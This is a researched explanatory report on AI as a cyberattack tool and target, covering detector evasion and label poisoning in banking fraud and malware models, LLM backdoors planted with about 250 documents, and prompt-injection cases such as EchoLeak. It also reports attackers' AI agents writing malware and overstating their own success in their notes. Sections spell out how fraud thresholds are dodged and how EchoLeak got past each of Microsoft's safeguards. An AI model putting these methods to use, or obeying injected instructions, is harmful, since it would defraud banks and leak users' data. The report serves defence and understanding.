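# Cyberattacks on AI systems, and AI-enabled attacks on banks, governments, utilities and warning systems

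## The systems at risk and the two roles of AI

Artificial intelligence is both a tool and a target in cyberattacks. Attackers use it to find weaknesses, write malicious software or imitate a colleague's voice. They also attack the trained models that banks, security teams and forecasters now rely on, because an attacker who can make a model produce wrong results can often deceive the people who trust it. The damage is greatest in services that society cannot go long without, such as payments, electricity, drinking water and emergency warnings.

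### Critical infrastructure and the computers that run it

Governments call such services critical infrastructure. In US law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the term covers systems and assets whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The official US list, *Critical Infrastructure Sectors* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare, information technology, nuclear reactors and materials, transport, and water.

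Dams and reactors are on the list for obvious reasons. Banks are on it because wages, rents and suppliers' bills go unpaid when payments stop, and government because so many other activities, from law enforcement to elections, depend on its offices. CISA made the reasoning more explicit in 2019, when it drew up a set of critical functions to accompany the list of industries. The set, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, includes payment, clearing and settlement; operating government; and preparing for and managing emergencies.

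Public warning services have no entry of their own. They fall under emergency services, a sector that depends on communications networks for "operating public alert and warning systems", according to CISA's *Communications Sector*. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, an accidental fire broke out at a small natural gas pumping station in Michigan. The governor used the national alert system to ask residents to turn down their thermostats, because the whole gas distribution system was close to collapse. Since the alert was part of the response, an attacker able to suppress it, or to discredit it with an earlier false one, could have made the effects of a local fire much worse without attacking the gas system itself.

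Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology (OT), which controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and refrigeration, whereas office IT handles data such as email, accounts and customer records. OT often uses programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch machinery. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how the two differ. An office can reboot a server when it misbehaves, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and its engineers and the vendor must test a software update thoroughly before anyone installs it. Office components last three to five years and industrial ones 10 to 15, sometimes longer, so some plants run operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches. Many older systems lack encryption,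 error logs or password protection. Isolation used to make up for some of these weaknesses, but cheap networking and remote access have reduced it. The guide also states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

### AI as tool and as target

In a recent case of AI as the attacker's tool, the National Security Agency (NSA) and four other US agencies warned in August 2026 that unnamed attackers were using AI to write scripts against internet-exposed controllers in the Siemens S7 series, a family of PLCs (NSA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The scripts passed for ordinary monitoring software and could read and change a controller's memory. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption. They stated the use of AI as fact but did not explain how they had established it.

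The weaknesses were old ones, such as known software flaws and unchanged factory passwords. Security experts told Sabin (*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026) that AI has not fundamentally changed how hackers break into such systems, but that it cuts the time and expertise they need. Before AI, an attacker might have had to obtain the device or study its manuals.

The US security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported an attack in which AI was the target. A North Korean group inserted malicious code into 131 packages of Mastra, a toolkit for building AI applications. Developers using the toolkit risked installing the malicious code with it. This is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting the data or components used to build a model so that it learns or does what the attacker wants. CrowdStrike's announcement contains no sign that the group used AI to carry out the attack.

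The two roles can also combine in one attack. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads. If the model follows the text as an instruction, the attacker can use the victim's own AI assistant to carry out the attack. CrowdStrike counted more than 90 organisations where attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools, according to its release in Softprom's *2026 CrowdStrike Global Threat Report* (2026).

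Defenders also use AI, which gives attackers more systems to target. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft guide for NIST, treats securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate but overlapping areas of work. For example, when a bank buys a model to catch AI-written phishing, attackers can try to fool that model.

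Many of the newer attacks, in both roles, involve AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a shell (the program through which a computer takes typed commands) or a payment system. The model receives the goal and proposes an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to propose the next action, until it reaches the goal or runs out of time or money. A chatbot's bad advice has no effect unless a person acts on it, whereas an agent takes actions itself. An agent with a shell can attempt a break-in, read the error message and try something else, and one connected to a company's inbox will read whatever strangers send. CrowdStrike found that detection leads (clues that its analysts may need to follow up) triggered by AI agents were growing 2.5 times as fast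 as those triggered by humans, though an employee's own agent may trigger one as well as an attacker's.

### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 15 goals. Five of these goals are enough to follow most intrusions. During reconnaissance, attackers gather information about the target, such as who works there and which machines can be reached from the internet. They then enter the network ("initial access"), perhaps with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw. They often start with an ordinary user's rights, so they try to gain the higher privileges of an administrator. They then move from machine to machine through the network ("lateral movement") until they reach what they came for. Finally, they manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data, which MITRE calls "impact".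 Spies may skip this last step because they only need to copy data out.

Real attacks skip stages. If a water company leaves a PLC on the open internet with its factory password, an attacker can reach it without crossing the office network. This is why the agencies behind the Siemens warning stressed taking PLCs off the internet.

Defenders have a poor chance of catching reconnaissance. Much of it happens outside their view, and MITRE's *Gather Victim Org Information* adds that it is so common that monitoring for it may produce a very high rate of false alarms. Once attackers get in, defenders can see more of their activity but have little time to spot it. In the 2025 criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike measured, attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to the release that Softprom carried.

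Another attacker goal that MITRE lists, "Defense Impairment", is to break security tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening. Many of those tools now contain trained models, so an attack on AI can be one step in an otherwise ordinary break-in.

### Detectors and their two errors

A detector is a model or rule that scores events, such as logins, files, payments or sensor readings, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A simple rule might flag any large transfer to a new payee. A trained model learns from past examples which combinations of features tend to go with fraud or intrusion, and gives each new event a score, say between 0 and 1. Either can raise a false alarm, which is an alert when there is no attack, or miss an attack by raising no alert.

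Moving a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error, false alarms or missed attacks, but increases the other. Suppose a bank scores a million payments a day and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. At a low threshold, the detector catches 900 frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, or 9,990, so only about one alert in twelve is real. A higher threshold might cut the wrongly flagged share to 0.1%, or 999 payments. More than a third of the alerts would then be real, but the detector might catch only 600 frauds and miss 400. The bank needs a better model or better data to reduce both errors at once. Because attacks are rare, even a tiny error rate on harmless events can produce more false alarms than there are attacks.

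Working systems face the same problem on a larger scale. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million detection leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*. That is about one notification for every 140,000 leads. An attacker can exploit either error. Evasion, changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it, causes a missed attack. A flood of false alarms may lead a tired team to raise the threshold or stop looking.

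Such models now sit at many points in the systems that matter here:

- Banks score card payments and transfers for fraud, often while the customer waits, so the model's verdict takes effect before any person sees it.
- Security products look for malware and intrusions. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* mentions vendors whose systems detect phishing emails and shut down suspicious scripts before they run.
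- In a security operations centre, the team and software that watch an organisation's systems and handle alerts, models help to decide which alerts deserve attention. NIST also lists automated incident response among the opportunities for AI in defence, which would let software act on an alert by itself.
- Industrial operators use models to spot odd sensor readings and to predict when equipment will need maintenance.
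- Weather services run machine-learned forecasts beside their physical simulations. A forecast becomes a kind of detector once somebody attaches a threshold to it, such as the predicted river level at which a flood warning goes out.

Errors do more harm when machinery is involved. CISA and eight other agencies warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that alarm errors can cause needless shutdowns or safety incidents and can distract operators into making mistakes. The agencies are equally concerned that people will trust detectors too much. Operators who rely on the model will miss what it misses, and over time they may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. In the agencies' survey of industrial uses, predictive models are used close to the machinery and language models mostly on the business side, so prompt injection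 is for now more of a problem for business systems than for the machinery.

### Where the evidence comes from

Investigators may have established that the attackers in an incident used AI, for instance from a model's logs. Someone may instead have inferred it from the speed of the attack or the style of the code, or nobody may have shown it at all. Headline writers constantly confuse these cases. Many details never become public, because private companies own much of the infrastructure and risk legal and reputational trouble if they report a breach. Most of the information that is published comes from organisations with a stake in how serious the threat looks.

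Government agencies can draw on intelligence and reports from victims, and they have little reason to invent a threat. But they write advisories to get owners to act. The Siemens warning mostly lists protective measures, which is useful to a plant engineer. Because it names no attacker or victim, an outside reader cannot check the claim about AI.

AI companies can see what their customers do with their models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including banks and government agencies, and had broken into several. The evidence that the hackers used AI is about as strong as it can be, because Anthropic runs the model. The degree of automation is harder to judge. Axios reported that Anthropic described this as the first documented "fully automated" cyberattack, but also estimated that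 Claude had automated only 80–90% of the campaign. Disclosures like this make a company look vigilant and its product look powerful. They also cover only that company's models, and no provider can monitor a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately.

Security vendors have the widest view of actual break-ins because their software runs inside their customers' networks, but they also sell protection against the attacks they describe. CrowdStrike, for example, ends its account of AI-driven attacks with a description of its own AI-driven platform. Its growth figures also need care, because earlier editions of its threat hunting report counted only intrusions with a human at the keyboard, while the 2026 edition adds automated attacks, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) noted. OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries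 Exploit and Target AI Systems*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary of the CrowdStrike report and therefore not an independent source. Journalists also rely on vendors. All five security specialists whom Sabin quoted on attacks against utilities work for security companies, although they said that AI mostly speeds up old methods, which is not the claim that would sell the most software.

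The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether AI agents can break through them from start to finish. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help and along routes that the designers had not planted. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Thesis9 also notes that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are therefore strong evidence of capability, but much weaker evidence of how a criminal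 with the public version would fare against a company that is watching for attacks. The institute has no product to sell, but it depends on developers for access to models without their safeguards.

Academic researchers attack models they have trained or obtained. They can vary one factor at a time, and others can repeat the work, which is rarely possible with an incident report. However, journals and conferences prefer to publish successful attacks, and researchers often assume an attacker knows more about the target model than a real attacker would, sometimes including its training data.

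## Deceiving and poisoning the models that detect fraud, malware and intrusions

Attackers get past trained detectors by evasion, which changes the input, or by poisoning, which corrupts the model before a bank or security company starts using it. Evasion is the older method and can be done without mathematics. For example, a malware author can test each new version against an antivirus product before releasing it.

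### Evasion as a search under constraints

Write f(x) for the score that a detector gives an input x, and t for the threshold above which it raises an alert. The attacker starts from an input that the detector would catch and looks for an altered version, x′, that solves this problem:

> minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ t and x′ still carrying out the attack

An attacker's effort or loss can be measured by the number of features changed, the hours of work, or the money a fraudster gives up to avoid detection. If the forgone money didn't count, evasion would be trivial, because a fraudster can always avoid an alert by not stealing.

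How the attacker searches depends on what they can see. With white-box access, meaning a copy of the model and its internals, they can calculate how much a small change in each feature would lower the score, adjust the features in the way that lowers it most, and repeat. With black-box access, they can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a score or just a verdict. They can then use trial and error, or train a substitute model on similar data, attack it with full access, and hope that the inputs that fool it also fool the target. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found credit card fraud detectors susceptible both to black-box attacks and to attacks transferred from another model.

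Researchers developed most of these methods on images, where almost any small change to the pixels gives another valid image. A small change is much more likely to break a program or make a payment invalid. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why. A malware detector scores a list of numbers that record features of an app, such as which permissions it requests and which system functions it calls. Computing the list from the app is easy, but there is usually no way to turn an altered list back into an app. For example, an attacker may calculate that spyware would evade the detector if its list showed no contact with the internet, but no working spyware matches that list.

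Pierazzi and colleagues therefore separate the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. An attack in the problem space can use only changes the attacker can make. The malware must still do its harm and look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the changes must survive routine clean-up, such as the removal of unused code. Even a permitted change has side effects, because borrowed code brings all its features with it, including some that may raise the score.

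The same researchers built an attack that worked despite these limits. They transplanted code from other apps into Android malware and tested the results on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The altered malware evaded both the well-known detector Drebin and a version that other researchers had hardened against evasion. Each evasive app took a few minutes to produce on average.

An intruder trying to evade a network detector can likewise delay traffic or pad it, but the commands still have to arrive in a form that the receiving machine accepts. An attacker who targets a power grid's sensor data or a weather forecasting model is also constrained by the laws of physics.

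### How to get under a fraud score

A small invented example shows the search at work. Suppose a bank scores each payment like this and holds anything above 0:

> score = −4 + 0.004 × amount + 2 if the payee is new + 1.5 if it is night

Such a score is a logit, which is a way of writing a probability. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance of fraud, and 3.5 means about 97%. A thief who has taken over an account wants to send 1,000 to a payee the account has never paid.

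| What the thief sends | What the bank scores | Score | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at night | the payment | 3.5 | yes |
| 1,000 by day | the payment | 2 | yes |
| Four payments of 250 at night | each payment | 0.5 | yes |
| Four payments of 250 by day | each payment | −1 | no |
| Four payments of 250 by day | the 24-hour total | 2 | yes |

The thief can get past the fraud model by waiting for daylight and splitting the payment into four, which delays the theft by a few hours. Neither change is enough alone. The feature that counts most against a small payment is the new payee, but the thief does not change it because that would mean sending the money to somebody else.

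The bank closes the gap by scoring the total the account has sent to that payee over the past 24 hours. The first two payments still pass, with a score of exactly 0 after the second, but the bank holds the third, which brings the total to 750. The thief still gets 500 and can take another 500 the next day if the customer has not noticed. An honest customer who sends a new builder two daytime instalments of 300 used to pass at −0.8 each time, but now triggers a false alarm at 0.4.

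### Experiments on fraud models

Real fraud models have hundreds of features, and an attack's success depends more on which of them the attacker can change than on how good the search method is. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without realistic limits on four public data sets, covering card fraud, online payment fraud, simulated card fraud, and loan defaults at the US lender Lending Club. The main attack was white-box, against a small neural network.

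After every step of the search, the software repaired the record to keep it valid, for instance by recalculating the monthly instalment from the loan's amount, interest rate and term. It also froze the fields that an attacker could not edit, such as credit bureau records.

Zeng and colleagues reported PR-AUC instead of detection rates at a single threshold. PR-AUC is the share of alerts that are actually fraud, averaged over every possible level of fraud caught. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ranks payments at random scores roughly the share of payments that are fraudulent, which is 0.035 for the online payments.

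| Data set | No attack | Attack without limits | Attack within limits | Within limits, after adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Simulated card fraud | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |

The fourth data set, of real card payments, has anonymised features, so nobody can say which changes would be valid.

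The unrestricted attack on online payments produced no valid records that changed the model's verdict, although it looks highly effective if validity is ignored. It could invent a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard, which a bank's software would reject before it reached the model. When the attack was limited to valid records, an average of about 94 attacks succeeded. That fell to about four when the fields the attacker could not change were also held fixed.

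The results for Lending Club were the opposite. The unlimited attack produced, on average, fewer than four records that were both valid and successful, so a tester who discarded the invalid ones would have called the model safe. An attack that followed the rules from the start found more than 2,800. These figures count every valid record whose verdict changed, not just missed defaults. Borrowers report their own income and the purpose of the loan, and choose its amount and term. When a model relies on fields like these, false but valid entries that change its verdict are easy to find. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that keeping records valid added little to an attack's running time, so attackers have little reason to skip it.

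Many banks use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees and have no gradient for an attacker to follow. Zeng and colleagues tested such models only with unconstrained black-box attacks and discarded the invalid records afterwards. The same procedure had given very misleading results on the loan data. How well tree models withstand attacks constrained to produce valid records is therefore still an open question.

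### An attacker who sees only the verdict

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) drops the generous assumption of white-box access. Its attacker learns only whether the detector labels an Android app malicious or harmless, and gets 20 tries per app. The attacker is a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it improves by trial and reward. At each step it either adds another fragment of code from a harmless app to the malware or submits the malware to the detector. It trained against a substitute detector with separate training data before attacking the real target.

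The data set held 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. The attack targeted seven kinds of detector, which used three sets of features. The test used only malware that every detector had caught, so the detection rate was 100% before the attack. The attack reduced it to an average of 21.2%. Where the substitute and the target shared a design, the rate fell to 3.4%, and the attacker needed fewer than four submissions per app.

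In a control experiment, an attacker that chose fragments at random from the same stock of code, and submitted at random moments, still evaded detection 59.4% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the trained attacker. Most of the weakness therefore lies in detectors that lower their score when somebody adds harmless code, though learning makes the attack better and quicker. One of the seven detectors was an exception. When substitute and target matched, it let through only 16.8% of the random attacks but 90.2% of the trained ones, so a vendor that had tested it with a crude attacker would have thought it robust.

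Starting from 100% also leaves out the malware that the detector would miss without any disguise. In McFadden and colleagues' figures, the detector misclassified 63.8% of malware from 2022 before any attack, because malware changes and a detector trained on older samples becomes less accurate.

### Which assumptions fail outside the laboratory

McFadden and colleagues calculated how each added fragment would change an app's features, but did not build and run every altered app. Their detectors also judge an app only by its contents, while commercial products usually watch what a program does once it runs. Adding harmless code to spyware does not stop it from copying messages, which such products could still detect. The 78.8% evasion rate against these detectors therefore does not show how often malware would get past a complete security product.

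Each try against a bank is a real payment from an account that the bank can freeze, so 20 failures would be expensive. Money also limits a fraudster, whereas FraudBench limits the attack by how far it shifts the standardised numbers inside the model. *CaFA* (2025) partly fixes this by searching for valid changes that take the attacker the least effort, but a complete analysis would need the price of stolen accounts and the value of what each one yields.

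Makers of antivirus products have no such protection, because an attacker can install the product on a private machine and test against it repeatedly. The security company Sophos found someone doing this in May 2026, according to its *AI Security 2026* (2026). On a rogue device in a customer's network, about a dozen AI agents were writing malware and testing it on virtual machines, one running Sophos's protection, one running CrowdStrike's and one with neither for comparison. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 techniques. Sophos later linked the operator to ransomware and data theft.

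The attacker's use of AI is established, because the attacker left all the tools and working files on a device that Sophos could examine. The success rate is not established, because the agents claimed in their notes that almost everything got through, but Sophos's analysts judged that the evidence did not fully support this. Sophos has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also volunteered that the agents had cut weeks of work to days.

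### What adversarial retraining recovers and what it costs

The usual remedy is adversarial retraining. The defender generates inputs that evade the current model, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, retrains the model, and repeats. The aim is to keep the model's error low even when inputs are changed in the most damaging way the rules allow, whereas ordinary training reduces error only on the data as collected.

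In FraudBench, retraining worked well on the Lending Club data, where the attack had done the most damage. The retrained model scored 0.316 under attack, about what the original had scored without one. The gains on the other two data sets in the table were smaller. Retraining did not help on the anonymised card data, where the attack had no limits and had done little harm. Clipping extreme values before they reach the model, a defence that takes less computation, either failed to help or made results worse on each of the four data sets.

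McFadden and colleagues trained their malware detectors over 15 rounds, against a newly trained attacker in each round. Afterwards, even attackers with white-box access succeeded less than 17% of the time. But the protection depends heavily on which attack is used in training. Detectors trained against an older attack remained more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection also shrank when attackers had code fragments that the defender had not used in training, and real attackers can collect fragments from any app store.

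Hardened detectors also lose accuracy as they age. Updating one on recent malware restored its accuracy but weakened its resistance to evasion. McFadden and colleagues propose repeating adversarial retraining with every update, which preserves both but makes this resource-intensive step a permanent requirement.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested detectors that adapt to new malware every month and reported worse results than McFadden and colleagues. Adversarial retraining made the detectors only marginally better at resisting attacks that alter the program file itself. It also severely reduced their ability to catch undisguised malware and made training much less efficient. The undefended detector had already resisted these attacks surprisingly well. The two studies used different detectors and attacks, so their results do not contradict each other, but a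 security company could not assume that it would get the better result.

An alternative is to build resistance into the model's design. In a monotonic detector, adding a feature can never lower the score, so stuffing malware with harmless code does not help it evade detection. But the model also can't use any feature as evidence that a file is harmless, and such evidence is often useful. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), which tries to improve on the idea, an earlier detector of this type lost significant detection performance. For a company scanning millions of harmless files, a small loss of performance every day may do more harm than an occasional successful evasion.

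### Poisoned labels

Because fraud and malware keep changing, detectors need regular retraining, which gives attackers a way to influence the model. A fraud model learns from past payments labelled legitimate or fraudulent. The labels come largely from customers' complaints and investigators' decisions, so a fraud that nobody reports enters the next training set as a legitimate payment.

A patient gang could exploit this. In the invented bank above, it opens accounts and sends thousands of daytime payments of 400 to new payees that it also controls. Each scores −0.4 and passes. Nobody complains, so the bank labels them all honest. Suppose that retraining on them lowers the weight for a new payee from 2 to 0.5. A stolen daytime payment of 800 to a new payee, which used to score 1.2, now scores −0.3 and goes through. The attack takes time and some fees, but most of the gang's money stays in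 its own accounts. The bank can make this harder by limiting how much new accounts contribute to training, and by testing each new version of the model on a fixed set of old, carefully checked frauds before using it.

Malware detectors have a related weakness in how their training data is labelled. McFadden and colleagues' data set counts an app as malware if at least two of the scanners on VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus products, flag it. A malicious app that at most one scanner flags is therefore labelled harmless, even if nobody meant to poison the data. The choice of labelling rule can change an attack's measured success rate as much as the choice of attack can. When the researchers raised the threshold to four scanners, the attack's success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%, partly because the substitute detectors became better guides to the targets.

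### Backdoors and the 250 documents

Bad labels in the training data shift a model's judgement in general, and routine tests may reveal the shift. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. For example, a fraud model with a backdoor might approve any payment with a certain phrase in the reference field. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include the trigger.

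*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor in a large language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. Researchers used to express this number as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which implied that larger models were safer because they train on more data and an attacker would need more poisoned documents. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data.

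Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random word fragments. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

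Researchers have not settled why extra clean data gives so little protection. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Another possible reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so it never contradicts what the model learns from those documents.

The same pattern held for behaviour more worrying than gibberish. Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B would answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They obtained a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service.

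Getting documents into the training data looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text when a snapshot is due, which is far more than 250 pages. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. All the models in the study were much smaller than today's leading ones, and none was a fraud or malware detector. Such detectors train on labelled records that a bank or security company collects, so an attacker cannot reach them just by publishing web pages.

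Defenders have since started to check finished models for backdoors. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage check meant to catch tampered LoRA models before a company deploys them. LoRA models are small add-ons that adapt a general language model to a particular job. Sophos, though, sees attacks on AI developers' tools as the only area where the targeting of AI is "happening right now", and regards most other AI threats as emerging or theoretical.

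### What the "poisoned" AI packages contained

The North Korean attack on the Mastra toolkit, the best-known recent case of poisoned AI, illustrates that difference. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes software packages that delivered ordinary malware. The company had announced that the attackers "poisoned 131 trusted AI framework packages", which a reader familiar with research on backdoors might take to mean 131 corrupted models.

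According to CrowdStrike, the break-in began when the attackers contacted a Mastra employee on LinkedIn and got the employee to click a malicious link during a video call. Microsoft (2026) reconstructed the next steps. On 16 June, someone published a harmless imitation of a popular date-handling library. A new version, published early on 17 June, contained the malware. Nineteen minutes later, someone used a maintainer's hijacked account to publish new versions of Mastra's packages that pulled in the imitation.

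The malware ran during installation, so a developer did not have to use the package to be infected. It collected browsing history and looked for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions. On some machines the attackers then installed more tools that gave them lasting control. Microsoft spotted the attack because this version of the main package was published by hand from an account with an anonymous email address, while the project's automated release system had published every earlier version.

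CrowdStrike counts "at least" 131 packages, Microsoft counts more than 140, and SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* gives 141, all published within 45 minutes. Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to a North Korean state group because the servers and methods match the group's earlier work. CrowdStrike independently names a group that Microsoft regards as overlapping with it. Neither company shows that the attackers used AI.

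Neither source reports that the attackers altered a model or its training data. This was poisoning only in the broad sense of tampering with components used to build AI systems. Such an attack could still lead to poisoned training data, because developers' machines often hold passwords to cloud storage and computing clusters, which an attacker could use to edit a training set directly. In this case, though, the thieves were after cryptocurrency, and AI developers were convenient targets.

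Attackers often spread malware through npm, the JavaScript registry that carries Mastra. It held 87% of the malicious packages that CrowdStrike identified in public software registries in the first half of 2026. In May, a criminal group compromised more than 300 packages in one day with malware that steals a developer's credentials and automatically publishes infected versions of that developer's packages. Microsoft advised Mastra's users to stay on versions known to be good and to turn off scripts that run automatically at installation.

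Both measures assume that a person decides what to install, but coding agents increasingly make that decision. Sophos warns that an agent may fetch a compromised package moments after it is published, without anyone reading the list of changes first. In one campaign it describes, at least 19 packages imitated developer utilities and AI coding tools. Along with malicious code, they carried hidden instructions that got the developer's own AI assistant to collect passwords and keys and send them to the attackers.

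## Instructions hidden in what AI assistants read

The packages that carried hidden instructions for a developer's AI assistant exploited how language models take in text, so they did not need a bug in the assistant's code. An assistant's software gives the model one long input containing the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and any material the task requires, such as emails, a web page, a support ticket or a log. The model then predicts what should come next based on all of it. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's words more weight than retrieved text, but this is a learned tendency that no software enforces. A sentence in an email that reads like an instruction can therefore steer the output much as a real instruction would.

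Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that prompts can't be checked as strictly, because natural language has no fixed format. An assistant also can't ignore what it retrieves. If a user asks it to answer the questions in an email, the email has to influence what it does.

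Researchers call prompt injection indirect when the injected instructions arrive in material the model retrieves. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules.

### From planted text to harm

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden text telling an AI agent to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. Nothing happens until the recipient asks the agent to summarise the inbox. The software then retrieves the email along with the others and adds it to the model's input. If the model follows the hidden text, it uses the email tool to send the messages with the user's own access rights. The attacker needs no password and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

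Such a leak requires an agent that can access private data, reads text from strangers, and can act or send data out. An agent that browses the web but can't access private data has nothing to leak, and an agent that reads only trusted internal files won't encounter an outsider's instructions. Most useful office assistants meet all three conditions. If the agent can make payments or change records, the attacker may not need private data, because a wrong payment or change is itself harmful.

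### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak confidential material. The attack worked when the employee later asked a question that caused Copilot to retrieve the email along with internal documents, even if the employee had never opened the email or clicked on anything.

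Reddy and Gujral describe how the researchers got past each of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier looked for injected instructions, so the researchers worded theirs as an ordinary business request to a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The user would still have had to click a link, so the researchers had Copilot include an image whose web address contained the confidential text. The chat window loaded images automatically, which would send the text to the attacker. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but the approved list included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

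Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

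Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. "Weaponized" is a strong word for a researchers' demonstration with no known victims. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, that let a phishing email make Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link. AI was the target in both cases, and neither account describes the researchers using AI to find the flaw.

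A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. The attack sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its own computers might not have detected the theft. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no evidence of real victims.

### Deployed agents in 2026

In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company described the prompts as an anti-abuse measure. This is the most serious of the year's cases in one respect, because a large company has admitted aiming such prompts at agents in real use. An agent on a developer's computer may be able to read source code and passwords, but the admission does not establish that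 any agent handed over data.

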